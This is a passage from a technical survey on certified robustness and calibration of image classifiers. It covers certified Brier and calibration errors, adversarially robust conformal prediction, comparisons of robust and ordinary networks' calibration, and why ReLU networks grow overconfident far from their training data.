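Suppose the test set has two predictions. One is right, with a score of 0.8 and an interval from 0.6 to 0.95. The other is wrong, with a score of 0.7 and an interval from 0.5 to 0.9. Without an attack, the Brier score is

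(0.2² + 0.7²) / 2 = 0.265.

In the worst case, the scores become 0.6 and 0.9, and the Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.9²) / 2 = 0.485.

The certified Brier score is therefore 0.485. If the intervals are valid, no attack within the radius can raise the Brier score above this. The real worst case may be lower, because there may be no perturbation within the radius that pushes a confidence score to the end of its interval.

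Emde and colleagues leave out predictions whose certified radius is smaller than the attack, because an attack could turn a correct prediction into a confident error if its label isn't certified. The certified Brier score therefore covers only part of the test set, and that part shrinks as the attack gets larger, so a user has to read the score together with the number of predictions it covers.

### The certified calibration error

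The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If a right prediction scores 0.6 and a wrong one scores 0.9, the first score is 0.4 too low and the second is 0.9 too high. These errors add up if the predictions are in separate bins, but partly offset each other if they are in the same bin. The attacker's best move therefore depends on which predictions share a bin, and changing a score can move a prediction to another bin.

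The same two predictions can be sorted into three equal-width bins, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67. Each prediction can end up in the middle or top bin, so there are four cases.

| Bin of the right prediction | Bin of the wrong prediction | Worst scores (right, wrong) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Top | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Top | Middle | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Top | Top | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.43 |
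| Middle | Middle | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.17 |

The worst-case calibration error is 0.65, compared with 0.25 without an attack. Here the scores that maximize the calibration error also maximize the Brier score, but this isn't always true. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, both predictions are always in the upper bin. The attacker then maximizes the calibration error, at 0.43, by raising the scores to 0.95 and 0.90. The scores that maximize the Brier score would give a calibration error of only 0.25.

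Emde and colleagues define the certified calibration error as the largest calibration error that an attack of a given size can cause on the test set. Finding it requires choosing a bin for every prediction and a score within that bin. This is a mixed-integer problem, because the choice of bin is discrete while the score can be any number in a range. The two predictions above allow four combinations of bins, but 2,000 predictions that can each reach two bins allow 2²⁰⁰⁰, far too many to try.

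Emde and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The solver first lets each prediction belong partly to several bins, then adjusts the bins and the scores in turn, with growing penalties, until every prediction is in exactly one bin. ADMM has been proven to converge to the best solution for convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one. The calibration error is not convex, so the solver can stop at a combination of bins and scores that gives a high error but not the highest possible.

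ADMM's answer is therefore not a strict upper bound, and Emde and colleagues call it the *approximate* certified calibration error. In their comparison, ADMM found values up to about 20 percentage points higher than a search that follows the slope of a smoothed calibration error. This is evidence in favor of ADMM, but it also shows that a reasonable search can miss the largest error by a wide margin. In their training experiments, they ran the solver 16 times with different settings and kept the highest result.

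The approximation can also be too high, because the solver works with the score intervals and never checks whether any perturbation produces the scores it selects. Since the other error lowers the result, the reported number could be above or below the true worst case.

The average distance between a prediction's score and its outcome is a strict upper bound on the calibration error, because errors within a bin can cancel but never amplify each other. In the example, this distance is at most (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65. The bound is crude, however. A classifier that always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its average distance is 0.18 even without an attack.

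### A stable score can be a wrong score

The main objection to certifying scores is that a stable score can be inaccurate. Suppose the program that always answers "cat" reports a score of 99% every time. Its score is perfectly stable, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. Kumar and colleagues concede this and warn that certificates can convey a false sense of confidence. They rely on the underlying classifier to be accurate.

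The certified Brier score partly answers the objection, because it uses the true labels. For the program that always answers "cat", it would be 0.88 at every radius, which is terrible. But an uninformative confidence score can also produce a good value. A two-class network that reports 50% for every prediction has a certified Brier score of 0.25 at any radius, better than the 0.485 in the example above.

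A test set also reveals errors only on the kind of inputs it contains. If the mole classifier is tested only on photographs of light skin, a low certified Brier score shows that its scores are reliable for such photographs, even under attack. But if it gives a patient with dark skin a provably stable score of 95%, the doctor would have no evidence that 95% is correct.

### Prediction sets that withstand an attack

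Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the true label even when the scores are inaccurate. It outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage, typically 90% or 95%. A set with many labels indicates that the prediction is uncertain.

To build such sets, the engineer sets aside labelled images not used in training, say 999. For each image, a program computes how badly the true label fits, most simply as 1 minus that label's softmax score. For 90% coverage, the program sorts the 999 values and takes the 900th smallest as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.15.

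If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the misfit of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The softmax scores do not need to be calibrated, or even good, for this to hold. A poor classifier still reaches 90% coverage, but its sets are larger.

An attack breaks the argument, because it makes the true label fit worse than it would have on the clean image. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, found that the coverage of ordinary conformal sets on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to about 30% under attack. Their remedy is to average the misfit over noisy copies of the image, so that an attack can change it only by a limited amount, and then raise the threshold by that amount. If the original threshold is t and attacks are no larger than d,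 the new threshold is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) + d/σ).

With t = 0.85, σ = 0.25 and d = 0.125, the threshold rises to 0.94. A label now needs an average softmax score of 6% to enter the set, instead of 15%. If the true label met the old threshold on the clean image, it meets the new one on the attacked image, so the coverage is still at least 90%.

The proof assumes exact averages, but the program estimates them from a limited number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on this error to future work. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out that the guarantee is invalid without such a bound, and added an allowance for sampling error.

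The correction can make the sets too large to be useful. With 256 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error for each of the two estimates involved, the threshold in the example rises above 1, so every label enters the set. With 10,000 copies, the threshold is about 0.97, and a label needs a score of about 3% to enter. When Yan and colleagues tested the corrected method alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the sets were uselessly large and often contained every label. They then reshaped the misfit values and changed the training, which made the sets up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet, a reduction that would take a set of all thousand labels down to about 59.

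Part of the problem was the bound. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, showed that Gendler and colleagues' method amounts to Kumar and colleagues' average-based bound. They used the distribution-based bound instead and got smaller sets with the same guarantee. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses programs that directly prove limits on a network's outputs, without adding noise.

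More recent work has focused on reducing computation. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each image, but its guarantee is weaker. With earlier methods, if the set for the clean image contains the true label, so does the set for the attacked image. The one-sample method ensures only that attacked images keep the promised coverage on average over the random noise, so an attacker who could predict the noise could defeat it.

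Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, apply a similar idea to label certificates. They replace the computationally heavy certificate with a quick test, such as whether the softmax score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the test approves an attack-flipped label at most 5% of the time, on average over future inputs. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and attacks of up to 0.14, their method approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for randomized smoothing. The certification step took one run of the network per image instead of 1,950. But the images used to set the threshold have no labels, so the guarantee limits the approval of flipped labels, not of wrong ones.

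### What the coverage guarantee assumes

All these conformal guarantees require the clean version of the new input to be exchangeable with the images held out to set the threshold, meaning that every order in which the images could have arrived is equally likely, as when they are all random draws from the same source. The attacked version does not have to be exchangeable, but it must be within the stated distance of the clean one. If a second hospital uses the first one's threshold but has different patients or cameras, the 90% guarantee no longer holds, even if nobody attacks the system.

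The images put aside also need correct labels. One version of the 2024 method by Zargarbashi and colleagues withstands tampering with a limited number of those images or labels, but the rest must still represent the patients on whom doctors will use the classifier.

Even when the assumptions hold, the coverage is an average over all inputs. If 5% of patients have dark skin, a classifier can reach 90% coverage overall while covering only 52% of those patients and 92% of the rest. Gendler and colleagues therefore also test a measure of misfit that tends to adapt better to different groups, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for each group.

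The average also hides differences in coverage between small and large sets. Suppose a ten-class classifier returns all ten labels for 800 of 1,000 images and a single label for the other 200. The 800 large sets always contain the right label, so the coverage is 90% even if only 100 of the 200 single labels are right. A user who took the 90% as the probability that a single label is right would be badly overconfident.

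## Whether robustness and calibration rise together

A softmax score is more useful if it matches the classifier's accuracy, so it matters whether robustness improves that match. People often merge two questions about this. The first is whether a single network's scores are better calibrated on inputs with large radii than on inputs with small ones. The second is whether networks that resist attacks are better calibrated overall. The answers can differ, because a network whose scores are best calibrated on its most robust inputs may still be worse calibrated overall than a less robust network.

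### Small and large radii in one network

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, studied whether robustness and calibration rise together across the images given to a single network. They used ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with test accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%. They computed an attack-estimated radius for each image, in Euclidean distance, with a search method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. They then sorted the images by radius into ten equal groups and compared each group's average softmax score with its accuracy.

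Accuracy and the confidence score both rose with the radius. The score was higher than the accuracy in every group, so the networks were overconfident. The gap was generally larger for fragile images and close to zero for the most robust ones. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most fragile tenth was relatively well calibrated.

Part of this pattern follows from overconfidence alone. Suppose a two-class network would be perfectly calibrated if its logits were half as large.

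| Probability of being right | Softmax score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 69% | 9 |
| 75% | 90% | 15 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 9 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 1 |

If the radius grows with the log-odds, as in logistic regression, the gap is zero at the boundary, largest at moderate radii, and small again at large ones. This pattern may also explain the exception on ImageNet, if many images in its most fragile tenth are near a tie between two classes. Qin and colleagues suggest instead that the exception arises because ImageNet's larger training set reduces overfitting.

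Halving the logits would close every gap in the table without changing a label or a radius. The better calibration of robust inputs therefore depends on how the network scales its logits and is not a fixed property of large radii. A more useful question is whether the radius helps correct the logits beyond what a single adjustment for all inputs can do.

### Softer targets for fragile images

Qin and colleagues propose a training method that provides a partial answer. It builds on label smoothing, which discourages extreme scores by setting the training target for the correct class below 100%. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others.

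Their method, AR-AdaLS, sets a separate target for each of ten groups of training images, sorted by attack-estimated radius. After each pass through the training data, the program checks the corresponding groups in a validation set. If the average score in a group exceeds the accuracy, it lowers the target for that group:

new target = old target − step size · (average score − accuracy).

If the average score is 90%, the accuracy is 80% and the step size is 0.1, the target falls by one percentage point. The program couldn't sort the training images by softmax score instead, because a network can fit its training data so closely that nearly all its scores are close to 100%.

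The attacks only determine which group an image belongs to. The network never trains on attacked images, although Emde and colleagues describe this as adversarial training.

Qin and colleagues also ran the method with a single group, so the last two rows of the table below show what sorting by radius adds. The figures are expected calibration errors in percent. ImageNet-C, like CIFAR-10-C, contains corrupted images.

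| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Fixed label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Adaptive, ten groups by radius | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Sorting by radius roughly halved the calibration error on CIFAR-10 and cut it by a third on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. Adjusting the temperature of the ordinary network, which corrects all the scores at once, gave a calibration error of 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and 4.26% on CIFAR-100. The radius therefore seems to identify images whose scores need a larger correction. The experiment doesn't show that the radius is the best way to find them, since Qin and colleagues did not sort the images by any other measure of difficulty.

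When each network was trained five times from different random starting points, the scores varied much more for fragile images than for others. Even the size of the correction that fragile images need may therefore differ from one run to the next.

These 2020 results concern attack-estimated radii. There is less evidence about certified radii. Emde and colleagues found that the predictions they could certify at every radius they tested had much lower certified Brier scores than all the certifiable predictions together. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these predictions may have scored better only because they were right more often. Park and colleagues' figures are more direct evidence, although they concern vote shares, which were too high where the certified radius was smallest.

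### Robust networks against ordinary ones

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, made the broadest network comparison considered here. They took 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences against attacks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they retrained each architecture without adversarial training or extra data. For ImageNet, they used networks that were already public.

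On average, the robust networks gave lower confidence scores to both right and wrong predictions. Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average score on wrong predictions, and by this measure the robust networks were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images.

Emde and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, their ordinary network had a calibration error of 3.06%, while the same architecture had an error of 20.69% after adversarial training. Calibration error was also higher with adversarial training on ImageNet.

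### Less overconfident and worse calibrated

The two findings are compatible because the average score on wrong predictions does not measure calibration. A classifier that gives every prediction a score of 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its average score on wrong predictions is still 90%.

Lower scores can reduce overconfidence in this sense while making calibration much worse. In the invented example below, the last column is the difference between accuracy and average score, and the calibration error is at least this large.

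| Network | Accuracy | Average score when right | Average score when wrong | Average score overall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 98% | 80% | 97% | 2 points too high |
| Robust | 85% | 70% | 45% | 66% | 19 points too low |

The robust network assigns far less confidence to its mistakes, but it also assigns far too little to its correct predictions, which are much more common.

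Emde and colleagues' attacks on scores suggest that their networks' scores were too low for many predictions. One attack raises the score of the predicted label and another lowers it. If raising the scores reduces the calibration error, many of them must have been too low before the attack.

| Network | No attack | Scores raised | Scores lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.06% | 5.19% | 11.87% |
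| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 20.69% | 11.92% | 25.59% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.70% | 23.72% | 25.17% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 9.03% | 0.91% | 13.54% |

Raising the confidence scores improved calibration for both adversarially trained networks and worsened it for both ordinary ones. On ImageNet, it removed nearly all of the adversarially trained network's calibration error. Lowering the temperature would probably achieve much of the same effect.

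### A calibration error that is too large

Underconfidence does not explain the whole conflict, because the studies also disagree about the expected calibration error of ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks tested by Grabinski and colleagues had an average error of 18.9% on clean images, close to the 20.69% that Emde and colleagues measured. But their ordinary networks averaged 67.4%, while Emde and colleagues measured 3.06% and Qin and colleagues measured 2.49%.

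A figure of 67.4% cannot be an ordinary calibration error for networks like these. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images, as is typical of the ordinary networks in the comparison. Even if it gave every wrong prediction a score of 100%, those predictions would add only 10 percentage points to the calibration error. To reach 67%, its average score on correct predictions would have to be about 37% or lower, but Grabinski and colleagues describe the ordinary networks as highly confident in all their predictions. The figure would be more plausible as an average score on wrong predictions alone.

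On CIFAR-100, the average errors were 30.8% for ordinary networks and 29.6% for robust ones. The standard deviations were 13 and 17 percentage points, so this difference is negligible.

On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues report lower calibration error for the robust networks, again contrary to Emde and colleagues. Both groups used a publicly available ResNet-50 as the ordinary network, so differences in training are a less likely explanation for the disagreement. Grabinski and colleagues had only five robust ImageNet networks and warn against generalizing from so few.

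In an earlier workshop version, Grabinski and colleagues claimed without qualification that robust networks are better calibrated. In the later version, they limit the claim to slight changes in the data and concede that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated on clean images.

Underconfidence alone could explain robust networks' calibration advantage on changed data, because low scores are closer to the truth when accuracy falls. If the robust network in the invented example drops from 85% to 70% accuracy on blurred images while its average score stays at 66%, the gap between accuracy and score shrinks from 19 points to 4. If the ordinary network drops from 95% to 70% accuracy and its average score falls only to 88%, its gap grows from 2 points to 18.

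### The role of architecture

Both groups compared ordinary and robust networks with the same architecture, so architecture is unlikely to explain the direction of the difference, but it does affect the scores. In the study by Grabinski and colleagues, four CIFAR-10 networks had unusually low scores for both right and wrong predictions. These networks used two designs, each trained with and without adversarial training. One design rescales the network's internal values to a fixed length, and the other combines three networks.

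Two other changes looked more useful. One filters out fine detail before the network shrinks its internal version of the image, and the other lets training adjust the shape of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The robust networks with these changes gave high scores to correct predictions and low scores to wrong ones. But only one network in the study had the adjustable activation function, so the evidence for it is weak.

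### What remains after recalibration

If a change of temperature can correct most of the scores, the difference that remains between networks is how well their scores separate right predictions from wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with clean images and two attacks, PGD and Square Attack. Most adversarial training uses PGD or something similar. Square Attack makes random changes until the label flips, so none of the networks trained on attacks like it. The figures are AUROCs of the softmax score.

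| Network | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained, with filtering | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained, adjustable activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

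On clean images, the ordinary network's scores separated right from wrong predictions best in both groups, though only narrowly in one. The ordinary network also did this best on clean ImageNet images. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks' wrong predictions tended to score higher than their right ones.

Adversarial training therefore greatly improves both the labels and the confidence scores for a user who expects attacks. On this evidence, it doesn't help a user judge whether the label of an unaltered image is right, and it may make that slightly harder. But the networks date from 2022 or earlier, they are robust only in the sense that known attacks fail on them, and none comes with certified radii.

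### Worst-case calibration of smoothed networks

Emde and colleagues evaluated 22 smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers that Hadi Salman and co-authors had trained with attacks of different strengths. For each classifier, they computed the certified accuracy and the approximate certified calibration error, their estimate of the worst calibration error under attack.

Among the networks with the highest certified accuracy at each attack size, the lowest calibration error was 10.90% for attacks of size 0.05, 27.83% for 0.20, 49.30% for 0.50, and 56.36% for 1.00. These sizes describe the attack, not the certified radius of a prediction, so the results don't show that predictions with large certified radii are badly calibrated.

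The worst case also tends to grow with the size of the perturbations allowed, because an attacker limited to perturbations of 1.00 can still use all the smaller ones. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 gives every prediction an average score of 90% and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero without an attack. Under Kumar and colleagues' average-based bound, an attack could lower the scores as follows.

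| Attack size | Lowest possible score | Resulting calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 81% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 29% |
| 1.00 | 24% | 66% |

Emde and colleagues used the tighter, distribution-based bound for their 22 networks, so the growth there should be slower, but it has the same cause. (The growth is not guaranteed, because they include only predictions certified at the attack size in question, and there are fewer of these at larger sizes.)

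Comparing networks at the same attack size avoids this problem. The following rank correlations between certified accuracy and worst-case calibration error are calculated from the paper's figures. A correlation of −1 would mean that the network with higher certified accuracy in any pair always has the lower calibration error, and +1 would mean that it always has the higher error. The number of networks falls at larger radii because networks with little noise cannot certify them.

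| Attack size | Networks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | −0.83 |
| 0.20 | 22 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 17 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 12 | 0.91 |

Against tiny attacks, the networks with higher certified accuracy also had lower worst-case errors. Against large ones, they had higher errors.

### Noise and training strength behind the reversal

The favourable correlation at 0.05 comes largely from the noise level σ. These are the figures for attacks of 0.05, grouped by σ.

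| σ | Networks | Certified accuracy | Worst-case calibration error | Certified Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5 | 78–84% | 11–17% | 0.09–0.13 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 70–77% | 15–18% | 0.12–0.17 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 48–66% | 16–22% | 0.15–0.26 |
| 1.00 | 3 | 43–46% | 23–26% | 0.28 |

More noise goes with both lower accuracy and worse scores. Among the nine networks with σ = 0.50, the correlation is only −0.40.

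Much of the damage at high σ probably exists before any attack. At σ = 1.00, an attack of 0.05 can change an average score by at most 2 percentage points, so the Brier scores of those three networks are probably around 0.25 or higher even on clean images. That is no better than reporting 50% for every prediction. Their ordinary calibration error can't be determined from these scores, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy.

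The unfavourable correlation at 1.00 depends less on the noise, since it is still 0.78 among the nine networks with σ = 0.50. The strength of the attacks during training seems to matter more. The next three networks all have σ = 0.50 and differ only in attack strength.

| Size of training attacks | Certified accuracy at 1.00 | Worst-case calibration error at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.6% | 51.0% |
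| 1.0 | 36.1% | 56.4% |
| 2.0 | 37.2% | 64.6% |

Training with stronger attacks increased the number of correct labels that survive a large attack, but it also increased the calibration error that such an attack might cause. Emde and colleagues call this a trade-off.

These totals do not show whether the scores could become too high or too low. Strong adversarial training may lower the scores, as it apparently did in the unsmoothed networks, and an attack could then push the scores of correct predictions even lower. The network may instead be overconfident in its wrong labels. Comparing the average score with the accuracy among certified predictions would help distinguish these two possibilities.

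### Training against attacks on calibration

Emde and colleagues tried to reduce the worst-case error with what they call adversarial calibration training. The method searches for the perturbations that most damage calibration over a whole batch of images, rather than those that increase the loss, then trains the network to label the perturbed images correctly. One version maximizes the Brier score and the other maximizes the calibration error, using the same kind of solver as the certificate.

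The experiment started from adversarially trained networks and trained them for ten more passes through the data, trying 16 settings for each starting network. It also included a continuation of ordinary adversarial training, to check whether additional training alone would help. The table gives the lowest worst-case calibration error among networks within three percentage points of the best certified accuracy.

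| Training | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting networks | 10.90% | 27.83% | 49.30% | 56.36% |
| More adversarial training | 9.99% | 27.15% | 42.72% | 51.71% |
| Brier version | 9.97% | 27.07% | 41.32% | 52.13% |
| Calibration-error version | 10.06% | 27.22% | 42.16% | 47.08% |

For attacks of size 1.00, the calibration-error version lowered the worst case from 56.36% to 47.08%. More adversarial training also produced half of that improvement, and it produced most of the improvement for attacks of size 0.50. For smaller attacks, the calibration-aware methods added almost nothing. The clearest benefit was in the certified Brier score at 1.00, which fell from 0.36 to 0.32 with more adversarial training and to 0.25 with the calibration-error version.

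The method reduced worst-case calibration error while certified accuracy stayed nearly the same, so the two need not improve together. But a possible error of 47% is still far too large for a lender or a doctor who relies on the scores. Emde and colleagues report consistent improvements on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers. On ImageNet, the improvement was only one or two percent.

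## Whether a radius reflects sparse or missing data

Researchers usually measure calibration and error detection on test images from the same source as the training images. But the doctor's mole classifier learned from few patients like hers. She could use a certified radius to detect this only if a shortage of training data made the radius smaller.

The radius formulas don't use the training data. Scher and Trügler point out the same property in their own robustness measure, which would work equally well on rules written by hand. If two hospitals had identical networks, one trained on a million patients and the other on a thousand, every input would have the same radius at both.

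### A radius that grows beyond the data

Suppose a logistic regression model has a single feature x, a decision boundary at 0 and a slope of 2, and all its training examples lie between −2 and 2. For positive x, the radius is x. At x = 1, the model's probability for its predicted label is 88%. At x = 10, the radius is 10 and the probability is nearly 100%, although there are no training examples anywhere near that point.

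The slope of 2 is an estimate, and with few examples, other slopes would fit almost as well. A Bayesian model averages the predicted probabilities from all plausible slopes, giving more weight to slopes that fit the data better. Suppose the plausible slopes follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The average has no exact formula, but it has a standard approximation, which *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) also uses for neural networks.

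1. The raw score at x is the slope times x, so the plausible scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2x and a variance of 4x².
2. The logistic curve, which turns scores into probabilities, closely resembles a stretched version of the normal CDF Φ. Averaging Φ over a bell curve gives another, flatter version of Φ.
3. Converting the result back to a logistic curve gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with

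z = 2x / √(1 + (π/8) · 4x²).

At x = 1, the square root is 1.60, so z is 1.25 and the probability is 78%. At x = 10, the square root is 12.57, so z is 1.59 and the probability is 83%. The table's last column shows a variance of 0.04, roughly what a hundred times as many similar examples would give.

| x | Radius | Single slope of 2 | Average, variance 4 | Average, variance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
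| 1 | 1 | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.8% | 82% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10 | nearly 100% | 83% | 99.9996% |

At x = 10, almost every plausible slope gives a probability close to 0 if the slope is negative, or close to 1 if it is positive. With a variance of 4, 84% of the slopes are positive, so the exact average can't rise much above 84% however far x is from the boundary.

Averaging doesn't move the boundary, so the radius at x = 10 is 10 in every column. The prediction there deserves about 83% confidence after training on the small dataset and almost complete confidence after training on the large one. Both confidence levels are correct only if the relationship between x and the class stays the same beyond the data. If the classes swap again at x = 6, the label at x = 10 is wrong, and averaging over slopes doesn't account for that possibility.

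### ReLU networks far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks built from ReLUs behave much like the logistic model, even though deep networks have curved boundaries. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each label's score changes at a constant rate, so the label whose score rises fastest keeps increasing its lead, and its softmax score approaches 100%.

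This happens for almost every starting input. The theorem requires that no two labels' scores depend on the input in exactly the same way within a region, and Hein and colleagues consider this condition almost certain to hold for a normally trained network. Changing the temperature doesn't help, because the lead still grows without limit after being divided by a constant.

Hein and colleagues don't discuss certificates, but their argument implies that the radius from the Lipschitz margin certificate grows in proportion to the lead, because the Lipschitz constant is the same for the whole network. The robust radius is at least as large as the certified radius, so it must grow too. With randomized smoothing, the noisy copies eventually all get the same label, so the input gets the largest radius the procedure can certify.

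Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a real image can't move arbitrarily far from the training images, and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's softmax score reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. After they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, over 98% of the images on each of four benchmarks still scored above 95%.

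They also tried to correct the problem in training. Their method, ACET, trains the network to give every class the same score on noise images, and on the worst perturbation of each noise image that an attack can find. These are the average softmax scores of two CIFAR-10 networks:

| Images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80% | 26% |
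| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 76% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 74% | 75% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise altered by an attack | 100% | 11% |

The images below the first row belong to none of the network's ten classes, so any label would be wrong. ACET lowered the scores for noise to about 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes, and helped greatly with house numbers. It made no difference for CIFAR-100 or the classrooms, perhaps because these are natural photographs like the network's training images. Even with ACET, scores for noise reached 99.9% when the noise was scaled up far enough, as the theorem requires.

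### A classifier that loses confidence but keeps its label

Other designs become less confident away from the data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes to the raw scores, and its contribution shrinks with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that the softmax scores of all labels in such a network become nearly equal far from every training example.

Such a network might have one training example of class A at −1 and one of class B at 1. Its raw scores are 4 · exp(−(x + 1)²) for A and 4 · exp(−(x − 1)²) for B. The boundary is at 0, and the Lipschitz constant is about 4.16.

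| x | Softmax score for B | Robust radius | Lipschitz certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 52% | 3 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 0.00 |

At x = 10, B's raw score is ahead of A's by less than one part in 10³⁴, so the softmax score is practically 50%. Yet the label stays the same for any change smaller than 10. The Lipschitz certificate computes its radius from the margin between the scores, so the certified radius is practically zero. Randomized smoothing counts how many noisy copies of the input the classifier assigns to each label. It labels every copy B, so x = 10 gets the largest radius the procedure can certify.

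A certified radius can therefore shrink where data are missing, but only if the network's scores flatten out there and the certificate uses those scores. Even then, a user couldn't tell from the small radius whether data were missing or the input was close to the decision boundary. In ordinary ReLU networks, the scores keep growing, and neither certificate would show that the input is far from all the training data.

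### The Bayesian correction in neural networks

Kristiadi and colleagues asked whether averaging over plausible weights would cure the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues had found. They proved that it does for ReLU networks with two classes, in the sense that the confidence no longer approaches 100% far from the data. It approaches a limit that depends on how uncertain the weights are. Averaging over the weights of the last layer alone is enough. If ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of average last-layer weights and λ is the variance in the direction where these weights are most certain, the limit on z is at most

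‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ).

For the logistic model whose slope has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, this limit is 1.60, which gives a probability of 83%, as in the earlier example. The result doesn't guarantee a low limit, since with a variance of 0.04 the probability is practically 100%.

Kristiadi and colleagues also proved that, under their approximation, averaging doesn't move the boundary between the two classes. They present this as an advantage, because the correction can't reduce accuracy. The fixed boundary also means that the correction changes no label or robust radius, even though it greatly changes the network's confidence far from the data.

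In one experiment, networks trained on the two CIFAR-10 classes that were hardest to tell apart were tested on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. The correction lowered average confidence on these images from 98.9% to 50.6%, while adjusting only the temperature lowered it to 97.6%. But the correction also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. Unless the network gets about a quarter of the ordinary images wrong, the correction made it underconfident on them.

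With all ten classes, the correction reduced the average confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, so the lower scores separated the two kinds of image only slightly better. On MNIST, averaging over the last layer still gave 99.9% confidence on very distant noise. Averaging over all the layers lowered it to 55.6%.

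The size of the correction also depends on how widely the weights could vary before the network saw any data, which the engineer chooses. Kristiadi and colleagues chose a value that kept confidence high on held-out familiar images and low on noise. Confidence far from the data therefore reflects both the training examples and a decision about how unsure the network should be.

### Thin regions, unseen classes and unrecorded features

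Data can be missing in several ways. Kumar and colleagues group them together as epistemic uncertainty, but the radius responds differently to each.

A region is thinly sampled when the training data cover the right classes but include few examples of a particular kind, such as moles on dark skin. The effect on the radius depends on where the region is. Suppose a classifier with one feature is trained on examples of class A only below 2 and class B only above 8. Large-margin training puts the boundary halfway, at 5. If the true boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 8, the label A has a 67% chance of being right at x = 4, where the radius is 1, and an 83% chance at x = 3, where the radius is 2. Here, the smaller radius correctly indicates more doubt.

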